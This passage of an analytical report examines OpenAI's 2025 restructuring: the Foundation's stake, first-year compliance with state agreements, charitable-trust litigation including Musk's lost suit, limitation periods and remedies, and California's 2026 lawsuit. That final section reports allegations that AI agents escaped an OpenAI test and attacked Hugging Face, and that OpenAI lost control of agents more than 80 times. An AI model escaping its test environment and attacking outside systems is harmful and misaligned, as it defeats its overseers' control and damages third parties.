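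### Whether the Foundation received fair value

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. That implies a total value of about $500 billion, or about $5 billion per percentage point, so even a small disagreement over the right percentage involves billions of dollars. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to its first two areas of work, health and AI resilience. A difference of five percentage points would be worth about as much as that whole commitment.

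The nonprofit's stake was much larger than the one in early reports. In January 2025 the press reported that its proposed share was worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the closing valuation, 9 to 19 percent would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. The larger percentage therefore added roughly $35 billion to $85 billion to the stake's value, and the rest of the increase came from the company's growth.

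The improved offer was not necessarily fair. Under the old structure, investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the cap. That right might have been worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, and an enormous amount if it built the technology it was founded to build. The Foundation exchanged that right for shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had not fully disclosed the terms of the warrant or the details of the caps. Without both, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. The group also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth when its safety committee might need to slow the company down.

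Aguilar and Bracy claimed that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value". The two states' documents only partly answer this. The Delaware Department of Justice retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction, and said one of Jennings's aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. OpenAI also reported that independent financial advisers had advised the Foundation's board. Independent advisers therefore did examine the deal, but Delaware's announcement gives no valuation by Moelis and does not state that Moelis found the price fair. California's memorandum mentions the Attorney General's own advisers but relies on OpenAI's representation. Neither document contains the independent appraiser's confirmation that Aguilar and Bracy said was missing.

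The Foundation's later gains do not settle whether its stake was large enough. By December 2026 it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quoted The New York Times. If the Foundation should have received 35 percent, a rising share price would have increased the shortfall.

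### Compliance in the first year

The memorandum's clearest deadline was for a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In its announcement, the Foundation connected the appointment to its commitments to the two states.

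Paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the Foundation's board, but Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. OpenAI had also written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role, which suggests an existing director leaving the company's board. "Current" probably means in office at the deadline, and Delaware's version simply calls for at least two Foundation-only directors. Still, appointing a new director rather than moving an existing one affected the balance of the board. In July 2026 OpenAI had also added the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors then sat on both, up from seven of eight at closing.

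The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document published by a coalition of critics a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That seems fair on the numbers, since two directors cannot outvote nine. They may have more influence on the safety committee, which is smaller. OpenAI's published defense is that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This is a reasonable argument for running a business smoothly, but it does not explain how the same people can check their own decisions.

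Some of the coalition's other criticisms go beyond the memorandum's terms. The coalition claimed that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, but it contains no such term. The closest term, paragraph 13, requires the company to provide the services and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. The coalition also pointed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which it said chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such contracts. If directors put their own interests first, a claim that they breached their duty of loyalty would be stronger than one based on the memorandum.

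The Attorney General's office has been more active on safety than on board structure. In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the office, replying to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. In late September, Bonta served a subpoena about incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The incidents included the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents responsible were running on models that OpenAI was still testing, so the committee's power to halt releases would not have stopped them. But the committee also oversees model development, and it could probably have demanded safer testing if it had known of the danger.

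In the lawsuit that followed in November, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accused OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He alleged that it had answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, a year of promised meetings and "timely information" had not given his office a full account of the incidents.

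## Suing to protect the charitable assets

If the Attorney General concluded that OpenAI had diverted charitable property, he would have to ask a court to order its return. Bonta has not done that. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that suit concerned cybersecurity and was brought under other laws. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, did take a charitable trust claim to trial. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

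### Who may sue

The Attorney General can sue on his own authority. Under *Holt*, a minority of a charity's directors can sue too. Anyone else can ask the Attorney General for relator status, which is permission to sue in the public's name. The relator usually pays for the case, but the Attorney General can still take it over or end it.

In April 2025, Supervising Deputy Attorney General Caitlin Noble rejected an application from Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she wrote that the request did not serve Californians' overall interest and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use". She added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI's lawyers say she also left questions about the nonprofit's federal tax status to the Internal Revenue Service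 in her letter.

Noble had good reason to suspect that Musk had a personal stake. He owned a competing AI company, and two months earlier he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Her reported reasons were about Musk and did not clear OpenAI of misusing anything. In June 2025 she declined to reconsider, writing that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

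By the trial, Musk had changed his demands and wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The change would have answered part of Noble's objection, but it came very late. OpenAI (2026) complained in an April 2026 court filing that he had abandoned the only remedy he had been pursuing and substituted others on the eve of trial.

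Musk did not need relator status for that case because he sued in federal court in his own name, as a donor. It is uncertain whether a donor can do this. In its October 2025 motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The claim went to trial anyway, but the jury did not reach the question of whether his gifts had created a trust.

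The Attorney General does not have to show that any particular donor attached conditions to a gift, because under *Pioneer Society* the purposes in a charity's founding document bind whatever the charity receives.

### What the Attorney General would have to prove

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would have to show that the nonprofit held property in charitable trust, and that those in charge let it be used for another purpose or for private benefit. In their May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers did not concede the first point but focused mostly on the second.

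The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* begins with OpenAI's transfer of staff and technology to the for-profit arm in 2019. It concedes that the new structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit. Its case therefore depends on showing that this control later failed.

The coalition's main evidence came from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors objected, Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The coalition concluded that a board unable to dismiss its chief executive could not protect the charity's assets.

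OpenAI's lawyers answered that the 2019 exchange was fair, citing the independent valuation. The nonprofit had received a capped-profit stake and kept the right to all profits above everyone's caps. They argued that nobody had diverted anything, since the nonprofit still held both interests for charity. As for 2023, they pointed out that nearly all employees had supported Altman, and that the nonprofit had since added independent directors and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

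OpenAI has the stronger argument about 2019. A fair exchange does not divert charitable assets, and the coalition's concession makes the structure itself hard to attack. The argument is weakest on the valuation, because the lawyers gave neither its amount nor the name of the firm that prepared it. The Attorney General could demand both. He could also ask whether the nonprofit bargained hard enough with later investors. The coalition, citing press accounts, claimed that the nonprofit would get only 2 percent of profits until Microsoft had received about $92 billion.

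The events of 2023 are good evidence that the board's control was weak, but they do not prove that the directors breached their duty. The directors may have reasonably judged that the charity's stake would be worth much less if the staff left. The Attorney General would also have to identify property that the charity lost because of a breach.

The coalition's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund is closer to an ordinary charity case. Altman legally owned this venture fund, and the coalition said he had kept this from the board. The fund had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, and he gave up control of it in March 2024. An insider's undisclosed ownership of a fund with the charity's name is serious, but the coalition did not show that he had profited from it.

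Both sides also argued about precedent. OpenAI's lawyers said the cases the coalition cited were nothing like OpenAI's. *People v. Orange County Charitable Services* (1999) involved telemarketers who raised donations under false pretenses, while *Lynch* and *Pioneer Society* were disputes over charities' assets going to their own members. This distinction is fair but limited.

But the lawyers did not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the coalition had also cited. In *Queen of Angels*, a California appeals court held that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. The court wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use". The Attorney General could use this reasoning against OpenAI without accusing anyone of theft, but he would still have to deal with the fact that OpenAI's purpose is much broader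 than running a hospital.

The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a charity whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. The comparison shows that a charity may pursue its mission through a business, but it doesn't help much with the question of private benefit, because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its subsidiary, while OpenAI's nonprofit shares ownership of its business with outside investors.

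A suit over the October 2025 recapitalization would instead be mostly about whether the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was enough. The Attorney General would also have to explain why he had agreed not to object. His best explanation would be new evidence that OpenAI had misled him.

### Time limits

Musk's case shows how much the deadline can matter. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

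Musk had three years to bring a charitable trust claim. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the claim had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued that the claim was older, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the caps on profits. The jury sided with OpenAI.

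The Attorney General has ten years under California's *Government Code section 12596*. If a claim arose on the date of each event below, the deadlines would be:

| Event | Three-year limit | Attorney General's ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the for-profit arm, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Removal of open source from the nonprofit's purpose, 2020 | 2023 | 2030 |
| Altman's firing and return, November 2023 | November 2026 | November 2033 |
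| Recapitalization, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

Either side could dispute these dates. The Attorney General might argue for a later one if OpenAI had hidden important facts from him, though that argument would be hard to make about the 2019 change, which OpenAI announced publicly. OpenAI might argue that any loss in 2025 dated back to 2019, but even then the Attorney General would have until 2029 to sue.

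The ten-year limit now also covers people outside the charity who help with a violation. In 2012 California's Attorney General sued a veterans' charity, Help Hospitalized Veterans, for diverting more than $4.3 million to expenses such as golf memberships and executive pay. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 556 (Irwin)* (2015), one of the charity's fundraising firms escaped because the court applied the usual three-year limit to it. The legislature then extended the ten-year limit to anyone who "aids or abets" certain violations.

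This change could matter for Microsoft, which Musk accused of aiding OpenAI's breach through its 2023 investment. The jury found that he brought that claim too late as well. The Attorney General could bring a similar claim until 2033. He would first have to prove a violation of the Supervision Act or another law listed in section 12596, and some of the listed laws probably do not apply to a Delaware charity.

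Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Press reports from May do not mention a filed notice of appeal. An appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Even if the verdict stands, it does not prevent the Attorney General from bringing his own claim, because it was about when Musk should have sued.

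### What a California court could order

In a charitable trust case, a court may order the return of property, forbid a transaction, remove directors or, in extreme cases, dissolve the charity. Because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, some of these orders are much harder to get than others.

Orders about the Foundation's own conduct would be the easiest. Both the Foundation and the company are headquartered in San Francisco, so a California court has power over them. The court could, for example, require a full accounting of the charity's assets or forbid the Foundation from giving up its Class N stock while a case was pending.

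A court could also order someone to return property or what they earned from it. If the company had paid too little for charitable assets, the most practical remedy might be to order it to issue more shares to the Foundation. Delaware law treats the company's stock as located in Delaware, but a court can order a party before it to transfer property held elsewhere. Taking shares back from investors who had paid for them in good faith would be much harder.

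The amount would be contentious. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the $38 million the Daily Journal reported Musk had donated. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the jury returned its verdict, and the judge never ruled on his method. The Attorney General would not have to separate one donor's contribution from the rest, but he would still have to work out how much of the company's value came from charitable assets and how much from investors' money and later work.

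It is more doubtful that the Attorney General could have directors removed. Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and to remove both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as officers of the company, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, but the judge never had to decide on those requests. California's statute on removing a charity's directors is in the part of the Corporations Code that most likely covers only California corporations. The Attorney General could rely on the courts' older power to remove trustees, but OpenAI would answer that Delaware law decides who sits on a Delaware corporation's board. The coalition's request to move all the charitable assets to independent nonprofits would face the same objection, because it would take away nearly everything the board controls.

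Dissolution is the least likely remedy. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and a California court would almost certainly leave its dissolution to Delaware. California could instead suspend the Foundation's registration.

If the Attorney General won, he could also recover his reasonable legal fees and costs, including those for auditors and experts, under section 12598(b) of the California Government Code. The court decides how to divide these fairly between the charity and any individuals he sued. He would have good reason to ask that individuals pay, since the Foundation's share would come out of charitable funds. If the court found his suit frivolous or in bad faith, it could order him to pay the charity's costs.

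### The 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In the complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards.

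Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that endangers the community. Both suit this case better than charity law because a badly supervised test may put the public at risk without taking anything from a charity. He also does not have to prove what the nonprofit's purpose was or which state's law governs its directors.

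The Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the unfair competition law and abatement, an order to remove the danger, under nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These other incidents are his answer if OpenAI argues that one past attack is not a continuing danger.

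Bonta also alleges that OpenAI barely answered his subpoenas and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, suing may get him more information than the subpoenas did, because he can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce evidence for the case.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. His response may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary. But it does not address the charge that OpenAI's earlier statements about safety were misleading, and other labs' difficulties would not excuse misleading statements.

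The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the October 2025 memorandum, and its title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes. Bonta could sue under those statutes because he had agreed in the memorandum only not to oppose the recapitalization. To sue under the memorandum itself, he would have had to show that OpenAI had broken a particular term, and the memorandum sets no fines.

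Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position, because any penalty it paid would come out of the assets he is responsible for protecting. Penalties against the company would cost the Foundation less, since it would bear the loss only through its shares. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid most of this problem and might also help the Foundation carry out its mission.
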